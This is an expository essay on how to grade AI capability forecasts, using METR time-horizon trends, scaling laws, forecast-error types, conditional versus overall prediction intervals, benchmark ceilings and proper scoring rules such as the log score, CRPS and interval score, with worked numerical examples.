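# Scoring AI capability forecasts when most of the uncertainty is structural

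## What an AI capability forecast states

An AI capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will be able to do a given thing. Research organisations, forecasting platforms and individual writers publish such forecasts, and governments and companies plan around them. To score one, a grader waits for the outcome, measures how far the forecast was from it and tries to work out why it missed. Few forecasts of advanced AI have resolved, meaning that their outcomes are known. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US policy research organisation RAND, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's record against.

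AI capability forecasts can come from expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power and extrapolations of past trends. Surveys and markets gather people's judgement. Compute models and trend extrapolations fit a curve to past results and extend it.

### Curves fitted to past results

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's performance to compute, data or parameter count. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and performance here usually means the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the relation between loss L and compute C as a floor plus a power of compute:

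$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The floor, L∞, is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. A sets the size of the excess above the floor, and α sets how quickly that excess shrinks as compute grows. Taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C, so the excess plotted against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−α). If α were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the excess, and halving the excess would take 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times the compute. To make a forecast, a developer trains several small models, estimates the three constants from them and puts the compute of the planned large run into the formula.

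A trend over release dates needs no figure for compute. The forecaster plots some measure of capability against the date on which each AI system came out, fits a line and extends it. The best-known measure of this sort is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt each of its software tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The suite holds 228 tasks, and for 29% of them no usable timing exists, so an expert's value stands in, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a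 curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR estimates h and β separately for each system. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon depends on both and equals h·(1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

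The doubling time is how long a quantity such as the time horizon takes to double. If it is constant, the horizon plotted against date is a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis, because every doubling takes up the same height. METR's first series, from March 2025, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and METR (2026) gives 196 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Equal steps up the axis need not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

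### Judgement

Experts can also simply state what they expect. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before.

Judgemental forecasts often start from a trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any AI system would have at the end of the year. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th was around 40.

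### Points, intervals and distributions

Cotra's 24 hours is a point forecast, a single value. The range from 15 to 40 hours is a prediction interval, a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome, here 60%. Both summarize a forecast distribution, the probabilities a forecaster assigns to every possible value of the outcome.

Three published figures don't determine the whole distribution. Cotra's figures fit a bell curve on a logarithmic axis well, and that curve would give a horizon above 100 hours about a 1% chance. Another forecaster could publish the same three figures and privately give it 5%. A grader who has the whole distribution can tell these two forecasters apart and apply a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The probability above 100 hours mattered in this case because Cotra later revised her forecast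 into that range. By 5 March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer system, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems on a new and harder set of tasks, which is within Cotra's original interval.

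Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated intervals. If a forecaster publishes twenty 90% intervals, about eighteen should contain their outcomes. If only twelve do, coverage is 60% and the intervals were almost certainly too narrow. Sixteen would be weak evidence of a problem, because a forecaster whose intervals each had a 90% chance of containing the outcome would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent. Calibration is the broader notion of agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Neither coverage nor calibration can be judged from a single forecast. Cotra gave her interval a 40% chance of missing, so a miss alone would not have counted against her.

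### Five ways for a straight line to miss

If a forecaster draws a straight line on a logarithmic axis, starting from a time horizon of 5 hours today that doubles every six months, the line reaches 20 hours after one year and 40 hours after eighteen months.

Part of any forecast error is due to chance. Individual AI systems scatter around the trend, so one release may score 17 hours and another 24 even if the trend line is correct.

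Parameter error arises when the model has the right form but the forecaster estimated its constants badly. If growth does follow a straight line, but with a doubling time of five months instead of the estimated six, the horizon is 26 hours after a year and 61 after eighteen months. The gap between forecast and outcome widens over time because the slope is wrong.

Structural error arises when no values of the model's constants fit what happened. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The points curve upward on the logarithmic axis, so no straight line fits them. After a year the horizon is 27 hours, almost the same as with the five-month doubling time. After eighteen months it is 141 hours.

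Input error is a mistake in a quantity that the forecaster feeds into the model. Suppose the line plots the horizon against training compute instead of the date, and the horizon doubles whenever compute triples. If the forecaster expects compute to grow ninefold in a year, the forecast is again 20 hours. If developers instead raise compute 27-fold, the horizon reaches 40 hours, and the forecast is wrong because of the compute estimate, even though the line is correct.

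That leaves measurement error, the gap between the capability and the number recorded as the outcome. An AI system's true horizon may be exactly on the line when its published horizon is not. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20% although the systems had not changed. The human times are noisy too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single attempts by its human testers fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Its task suite also has too few long tasks, and since May 2026 METR has warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which would include the 20 hours in this example.

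### What a published interval covers

Statistics textbooks give a standard interval for a forecast from a fitted line. Let y be the logarithm of the horizon and x the release date, and let the forecaster fit the line to n past systems. The variance of the forecast at a future date x_f is

$$s^2\left[\,1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_f - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\right]$$

where s² is the variance of the past points around the line and x̄ is their average date. The 1 in the bracket stands for chance, the scatter of the next system around the line. The term 1/n allows for error in the line's height and the last term for error in its slope, so together they cover parameter error. They shrink as data accumulate. The formula has no term for a line that bends or for a badly forecast input. It catches measurement error only in part. Noise that differs from system to system scatters the points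 and so raises s², while an error common to all of them shifts the whole line and leaves no trace.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, used METR's data to test the effects of both kinds of measurement error. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is expected if such errors mostly raise or lower the trend line without changing its slope.

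Resampling has the same limit. In a bootstrap, the analyst resamples the data many times at random, refits the model each time and reports the spread of the answers. Every refit uses the form the analyst chose, so resampling cannot reveal that the form is wrong. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR (2026) explains that these error bars come from a bootstrap. The procedure resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. It assumes that the success curve is logistic and treats the human times as exact. The interval describes a measurement, and a forecaster who extends a trend through such points also leaves out any uncertainty that the intervals omit.

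Some published bands cover even less of the uncertainty. Zhao and Ren illustrate extrapolation with a 90% band that widens as the forecast moves beyond the pilot runs, and they label it as conditional on the floor and the power-law model. The band is also for the mean of the log excess loss, so it excludes the scatter of a single training run. They add that estimating the floor brings further uncertainty. For example, suppose one pilot run reaches a loss of 2.50 and another, with ten times the compute, reaches 2.30. Floors of 1.5 and 2.0 both fit these runs exactly. At a hundred times the first run's compute, they give similar forecasts of 2.14 and 2.18, but at a hundred thousand times they give 1.83 and 2.04. Further pilot runs would narrow the choice of floor. However, Zhao and Ren also point out that a change in the training method or the data can alter the curve itself, and pilot runs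 made before the change would not show that.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four reasonable curves to METR's time-horizon data. The curves fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. The straight-line version gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, or growth by a factor of five to nine a year. That range is fairly tight for a claim of this kind, but it assumes the straight line is correct and so leaves out the uncertainty about which curve to use.

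An expert forecasting by judgement can widen an interval for any reason, including a suspicion that the trend is about to break. But the percentiles don't show those reasons, so a reader of "15 to 40 hours" cannot tell how much of that width, if any, the forecaster added for a possible break in the trend.

Suppose the forecaster with the six-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 40 hours in eighteen months, with a 90% interval from 20 to 80 hours. Doublings then speed up, and the horizon turns out to be 141 hours. The forecaster replies that the interval assumed a steady doubling time and was sound under that assumption, which failed. If a grader accepts this reply, no break in the trend can ever count against the forecast, but a grader who rejects it may be scoring the forecaster on a claim they never made, that the horizon had a 90% chance of falling within the interval with everything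 considered.

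## Establish what was claimed and what counts as the outcome

### Two readings of an interval

The interval of 20 to 80 hours can mean two things. If it states the forecaster's whole belief, the forecaster gives that range a 90% chance, and the other 10% has to cover every way the outcome could fall outside it, including a break in the trend. If it is conditional on the model, the chance is 90% provided that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, and the forecaster has not said how likely that is.

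Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the relation between the two. Their paper is about estimating the risk of catastrophes, but the identity holds for any event X and any argument about it. If A means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + [1 - P(A)]\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

A calculation gives P(X | A), the probability of an outcome X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound, but a reader who has to act needs P(X). In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the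 argument is flawed.

In the time-horizon forecast, X is the event that the outcome lies between 20 and 80 hours. A doesn't require growth to be exactly exponential, since no real trend is. Ord and colleagues ask only that a model be adequate, meaning that it predicts the features of interest at the precision required, so here a straight line need only be close enough for a forecast eighteen months ahead. They also split A into the adequacy of the background theory, the adequacy of the model and the correctness of the calculations, and multiply the probabilities. If a grader gives the theory (that task length measures difficulty and that progress is regular) a probability of 0.9, the straight line 0.8 and the calculations 0.97, the product is about 0.7. The calculations are worth including because published work can contain errors in them. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature*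 and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results, and METR made an error of this kind in its curve fitting.

If the interval would still catch the outcome 40% of the time when the argument fails, then

$$P(X) = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

For anyone who shares these judgements, the published 90% interval is a 75% interval. The 40% is the hardest figure to defend, because it assumes the model is wrong in some unspecified way. A grader who doesn't want to guess it can bound P(X) by setting the figure to 0 and then to 1, which gives a range of 63% to 93%.

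Ord and colleagues say the correction is negligible for moderate probabilities, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%, but they are considering arguments with a very small chance of being flawed. A trend extrapolation is much more likely to be flawed, so the correction is noticeable even in the middle of the distribution and far larger in the tails. A bell curve on a logarithmic axis, fitted to the interval, gives about a 0.14% chance that the horizon exceeds 141 hours. If the straight line has a 30% chance of failing, and the horizon has a 20% chance of exceeding 141 hours if the line fails, the total probability is 0.7 × 0.0014 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%.

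Sometimes the publication makes clear how to read a forecast's range. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours was a personal judgement about the end of 2026, so it expressed Cotra's full uncertainty. Zhao and Ren labelled their band as conditional. Many other forecasters print a regression band beside a headline date without explaining it, so the grader has to decide how to read it.

### When the model fails

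Some would hold a forecaster to such an interval because readers acted on it. METR's chart shows how far that can go. Nguyen and Fithian report that it helped to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders supported. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Because screenshots rarely include the footnotes, readers may not see the chart's caveats. This is a good reason to score an interval as its readers understood it, but a weaker reason to condemn the forecaster's judgement, because a reader's interpretation is poor evidence of what the forecaster believed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable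 Tasks* (2026) reports *MIT Technology Review*'s view that readers often misinterpreted the chart because its measures are complex.

The other complaint is that nobody can observe whether the condition holds, because "the model was right" has no resolution date. Replacing "right" with "adequate" helps only if adequacy has its own test. If it just means that the outcome landed near the forecast, the interval can never miss while the condition holds. A usable test relies on other data, for example whether the trend across systems released between the forecast and its target date still had a doubling time within the range of the original fit. The condition can therefore be checked in principle, but often only after the forecast has resolved. In the example, the accelerating trend reached 27 hours after a year and a steady five-month doubling reached 26, which is too close for a grader to tell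 them apart from one or two systems.

Forecasters often published their caveats, and METR is unusually open about its own. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR explained that it kept a simple two-parameter curve partly so that people could understand the method. It also puts its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the chart itself. But such caveats seldom include a number. A forecaster who writes that the trend may not continue, without saying how likely that is, has given P(X | A) but not P(A). That forecaster can fairly deny having promised 90% overall, but has also made no overall forecast, and so can't claim credit when the trend breaks and the outcome still falls inside the interval.

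The better argument for leniency is that model-conditional intervals are useful. Someone who puts the chance of a steady trend at 50% can enter that figure in the identity and get 0.45 + 0.20, or 65%, from the same published interval. If the forecaster had already mixed in their own allowance for a broken trend, the second modeller would have to guess its size and remove it first. Penalising forecasters for publishing conditional intervals would discourage them from providing something other modellers need.

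Neither side's argument defeats the other, because they concern different quantities. The practical rule is to score both readings and label them. Under the first label, "as stated", every outcome counts against the published probability. Under the second, "given the model", only the forecasts whose condition held count, and the grader reports how often it failed. Suppose a forecaster publishes twenty 90% intervals from straight-line trends, and the grader tests each trend with a rule fixed beforehand:

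| | Trend stayed steady | Trend broke | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Outcomes inside the interval | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Coverage | 92% | 25% | 65% |

Overall coverage is the average of coverage when trends held and when they broke, weighted by how often each happened, so it is 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.65. The intervals were about right when the trends held, but much too narrow as stated because trends broke 40% of the time.

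The grader has to check whether the condition held for the hits as well as the misses. If the grader had checked only the seven misses and excluded the six in which the trend broke, 13 of the remaining 14 intervals would have contained their outcomes. That procedure can only raise coverage, however bad the forecaster is.

### Which number is the outcome

Scoring also requires a number to compare with the forecast, and "METR's time horizon" is ambiguous because METR has changed the measure. Its first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and moved its tests to different software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The new suite had 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

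METR's horizon estimates changed with the new tasks and software, although the AI systems were the same. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6. Estimates fell for the older systems and rose for the newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and random noise, and a small share to the new software. It also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean the quantity it was estimating had shifted a little. A forecast of 90 to 180 minutes for GPT-5 would have been right on the first suite and wrong on the second.

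In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues found on the harder tasks does not simply extend the old series, which ended in May with Claude Mythos. Faisal, relying on *The Information*, also writes that the best systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Both reports can be true, because a system completes some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. But a forecast of "a week-long task" might resolve as correct while a forecast of a 40-hour horizon would fail.

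A grader therefore has to write down which suite counts, at what success rate, for which systems and as of what date. The choice of systems matters because the longest horizon METR has published can be well below the longest that any system has. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the systems for which it has published no horizon. The date matters because METR corrected its figures in March 2026, and graders using the old and new figures could reach different verdicts on the same forecast.

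The fairest default is to score a forecast on the measure available when it was made and report the value on the current measure beside it. If the old measure no longer exists by the target date, the grader can build a conversion from systems that METR measured both ways. For the five recent systems with horizons on both suites, the ratio of new to old ranges from 1.07 to 1.55, with a geometric mean of 1.23. A forecast of 20 hours on the old suite thus corresponds to about 25 hours on the new one, or 21 to 31 hours across the range of ratios.

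### How far the published number can move

Even once the suite is fixed, the horizon is uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite. Cotra attributes this to the suite being nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 succeeded on most of the tasks, and no task is longer than 30 hours, which leaves few results to limit how far the fitted success curve can extend.

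When METR examined its own method in March 2026, it found that a better record can lower a model's estimated horizon. An analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so a few failures there force a shallower slope, which moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks.

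Other changes that a reasonable analyst might make also move the estimate, some of them further:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 11 h 59 min | METR |
| Other success curves | Up to 35% lower | METR |
| Leave out tasks with public descriptions | 7 h 11 min | METR |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | METR |
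| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | METR |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min | METR |
| Count people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher (all systems) | ErnestScribbler |

If human times are noisy, the longest ones are probably overestimates, and a system that succeeds on those tasks gets too much credit. To adjust for this, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. It regards the result as rough and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The public-task result comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

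Nearly all of METR's variations reduce the estimate, and most stay within the published interval. Counting failed attempts raises it, because METR averages only over people who finished, which makes a task that half its testers failed look shorter than it was. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be tested with METR's public data. If METR assigned stronger testers to harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

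Tests on held-out tasks give some evidence on which curve to prefer. When METR fitted each curve without one family of related tasks and then predicted the results on that family, a logistic curve with the same slope for every system did best. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a noise-adjusted horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes, which METR lists as 6% below the unadjusted figure, so the unadjusted figure must be a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian started from this shared slope and let the relation between human time and difficulty bend. Their version did better on all twelve proper-scoring measures they applied to held-out tasks. The horizons that changed most were those between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of them moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The three fits nearly agree for the strongest systems. A grader should therefore worry about the curve's shape when scoring forecasts about the GPT-4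 generation, and more about the small number of long tasks when scoring forecasts about 2026.

### Scoring against an uncertain outcome

Whether measurement error should count against the forecaster depends on what they forecast. If the question was "What will METR publish?", the forecast had to account for noise in METR's measurement, so the grader uses the published number unadjusted. If the forecast was about the capability itself, the grader should allow for measurement error before scoring.

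The sound way to do this is to widen the forecast. Let the published value, on a logarithmic scale, be the true value plus an independent error. If the forecaster's distribution for the true value has variance σ_f² and the error has variance σ_e², the implied distribution for the published value has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

Suppose a forecaster had put Opus 4.6's true horizon at 6 hours, with a 90% interval of 4 to 9 hours. Scored directly against the published 12 hours, this is a bad miss, since under the forecast a value that high had a chance of about one in 400. But measurement error could have made a lower true horizon look like 12 hours. In natural logarithms, the forecast's standard deviation σ_f is 0.25, and the distance from 12 down to 5.3 implies a measurement error σ_e of about 0.42. Combining them in quadrature gives 0.48. The 90% interval for the published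 number then runs from 2.7 to 13.3 hours, which includes 12, and the chance of a value that high becomes one in 13.

Leaving the forecast alone and spreading the outcome instead makes the scoring rule improper, because it counts the measurement error twice. The grader treats the true horizon as a distribution around METR's estimate of 12 hours and averages the score over it, which in this example gives the interval of 4 to 9 hours about a quarter of a hit. But METR's estimate already differs from the true horizon, and the grader adds the error again by spreading the outcome around that estimate. Forecasters who know this will expect a better average score if they publish a wider forecast than they believe.

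Both methods need an error size, but the published interval covers only part of the uncertainty because it leaves out the noise in the human times. A grader can check how much this matters by scoring the forecast against several defensible outcomes. The forecast interval of 4 to 9 hours misses if the outcome is 11 hours 59 minutes, but hits if it is 7 hours 38 minutes or 7 hours 11 minutes. Since the verdict depends on an analyst's choice, the grader should record the forecast as "unresolved" or report a score for each outcome, rather than count it as a clear failure.

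### Ceilings

A benchmark ceiling is harder to repair, because the missing information was never collected. When a system's time horizon is above 16 hours, METR's old suite shows little more than that. The grader can still score each forecast on the probability it gave to a horizon above 16 hours. A forecast with a median of 20 hours and a 90% interval of 10 to 40 gave this 70%, and one with a median of 60 hours and an interval of 30 to 120 gave it 99.9%. If the true horizon was 20 hours, the first forecast's median was exactly right, but the second forecast still scores better. A median of 600 hours would have scored as well as 60. The scoring rule remains proper, but it no longer penalizes forecasts that are too high.

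Using the point estimate instead does not solve the problem. Near the ceiling, that estimate depends heavily on the function METR chose for the curve, so scoring against it partly grades forecasters on that choice. When a forecast covers values beyond the ceiling, it is better to record the coarse result at the time and score the forecast in full only if someone later measures the same system on a harder suite.

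Thin coverage is also a problem well below the top of the suite. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons that drew attention in 2025 lay between one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks, and that the topics were public, so a company could train towards them, perhaps without meaning to. One more success in that range could shift the horizon noticeably. A reader of the post replied that many different curves still produce the exponential trend. That defends the slope across many systems but is little help in scoring a forecast about one system.

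### Benchmark horizons and real work

All of this assumes that the time horizon is the right thing to score. The objection is that horizons measured on benchmarks far exceed what AI systems manage in actual jobs. METR agrees with much of this objection. Its tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, and a "two-hour" task is one that would take two hours for a newcomer without an experienced employee's context. METR also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

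The largest figures come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for the same systems. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam derived his estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than from direct METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

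Other evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't express it as a multiple. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index. According to Newsroom America, the models in METR's November update also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

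Naam's data have no bearing on whether a forecast of METR's 50% horizon was correct. A forecast that AI systems would do a week of a software engineer's job needs more support than a 40-hour METR horizon. When a forecaster extrapolates the horizon and then draws a conclusion about jobs or research, the grader should score the horizon and the conclusion separately, because the step between them is an assumption that can fail while the trend holds.

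How badly the benchmark fails as a proxy for work inside companies depends on whether the gap between them is constant. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take about 18 months at the current rate of one every 3.6 months. If the gap is constant, work inside companies would follow the same curve as the benchmark, about 18 months later. Naam argues that the gap is growing, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. If that continues, no fixed delay will convert benchmark results into real-work results, and forecasts about real work will need outcomes measured on real work.

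## Choose a scoring rule and a scale

### Why counting hits is not enough

A forecaster can reach any coverage without knowing anything about AI. Nine intervals from one second to a million years, plus a tenth that is sure to miss, give exactly 90%. Coverage also hides differences between serious methods. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a random series whose next value is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. They then built 95% intervals for 100,000 steps in three ways:

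| How the interval was built | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution of each next value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| One fixed interval from the long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width that keeps 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three have practically the same coverage. The last method looks best if we also compare widths, but it gets its narrower width by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict. The interval score, defined below, ranks the true distribution first.

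Counting misses also ignores how far the outcome fell outside the forecaster's range. If the range is 15 to 40 hours, outcomes of 41 hours and 1,600 hours each count as one miss, although the second suggests that the forecaster's whole understanding was wrong.

### What makes a rule proper

A scoring rule turns a forecast distribution P and an outcome x into a number S(P, x). Gneiting and Raftery treat the number as a reward, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats it as a penalty. Here it is a penalty, so lower is better. Let Q be what the forecaster believes, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty for publishing P if outcomes really follow Q. The rule is proper if

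$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper rule, any forecast other than the forecaster's actual belief has a worse expected score.

Many natural scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. For example, a grader might score forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who thinks a system has a 60% chance of passing a test would then expect to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by reporting 60%, but 0.60 by reporting 100%.

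Gneiting and Raftery showed how large this effect can be with 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five runs of a weather model. The runs were too close together, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars against a typical spread of 2.13, so the spread needed multiplying by about 1.55. They looked for the multiplier that gave the best average score under each scoring rule. When the score was the probability given to pressures within one millibar of the outcome, the best multiplier was 0.02, so a forecaster trying to maximize that score would make a curve that was already too narrow fifty times narrower.

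The log score, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is the negative logarithm of the density p that the forecast gave to the outcome:

$$\text{LogS}(P,x) = -\ln p(x)$$

The proof that it is proper takes one line. If the forecaster believes Q, with density q, but publishes P, the extra penalty to expect is

$$S(P,Q)-S(Q,Q) = -\int q(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx \;\ge\; -\int q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}-1\right)dx \;\ge\; 0$$

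The first inequality holds because ln z is never more than z − 1. The second holds because p and q are both densities, so p integrates to at most 1 over the region where q is positive. Since ln z equals z − 1 only at z = 1, the extra penalty is zero only if p and q agree, which makes the log score strictly proper. This extra penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Three rules that use distance

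The log score depends only on the density at the outcome itself. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole distribution. For every threshold y the forecast gives a probability F(y) that the outcome will be at most y, and afterwards each of those statements is either true or false. The CRPS squares each gap between the probability and the truth and adds up the squares:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(y)-\mathbf{1}\{y\ge x\}\big)^2\,dy = E|X-x| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

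Here 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The right-hand form is easier to compute, since a grader can average over random draws. It also shows that the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a grader can compare point forecasts with full distributions.

Many forecasters publish only a few percentiles. The quantile score grades one of them. If r is the forecaster's percentile at level τ (0.8 for the 80th percentile), the penalty is

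$$\text{QS}_\tau(r,x) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(x-r) & \text{if } x\ge r\\ (1-\tau)\,(r-x) & \text{if } x<r\end{cases}$$

An 80th percentile should be too low only one time in five, so the penalty per hour of error is four times as large when it is too low as when it is too high.

The interval score combines the two ends of a prediction interval. For an interval from l to u that has a stated probability of 1 − α, it is the width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses:

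$$\text{IS}_\alpha(l,u;x) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the quantile scores for the interval's two ends, where α is the probability the forecast places outside the interval. The multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval and 5 for a 60% interval, such as the one Cotra gave for the end of 2026. Gneiting and Raftery trace the score to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

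Quantile and interval scores are proper but not strictly proper, because they depend only on the quantiles or interval that the forecaster has to state. *Prediction scores*, part of the documentation for the statistics package inlabru, describes such scores as typically sensitive only to summary information. Two forecasters who both publish an interval of 15 to 40 hours get the same interval score even if one has a median of 18 hours and the other 30.

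### How the rules treat a far miss

The rules disagree most about outcomes far outside the forecast. The bell curve that fits Cotra's percentiles on a logarithmic axis is centred on 24 hours and has a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. Using that curve for the log score and the CRPS, and her 15 to 40 hours for the interval score, four possible outcomes give these penalties, with distance measured in doublings:

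| Outcome | Inside the interval? | Log score | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 hours | No | 3.7 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 400 hours | No | 12.4 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| 1,600 hours | No | 26.8 | 5.6 | 28.0 |

Each step after 100 hours adds two doublings. The CRPS increases by 2 each time and the interval score by 10, because both grow in proportion to distance. The log score increases by 8.7 and then by 14.3, because the log penalty for a bell curve grows with the square of the distance. A forecast that gives the outcome zero density has an infinite log penalty. A forecast with fatter tails would have a much smaller log penalty at 1,600 hours, but a slightly larger one at 27.

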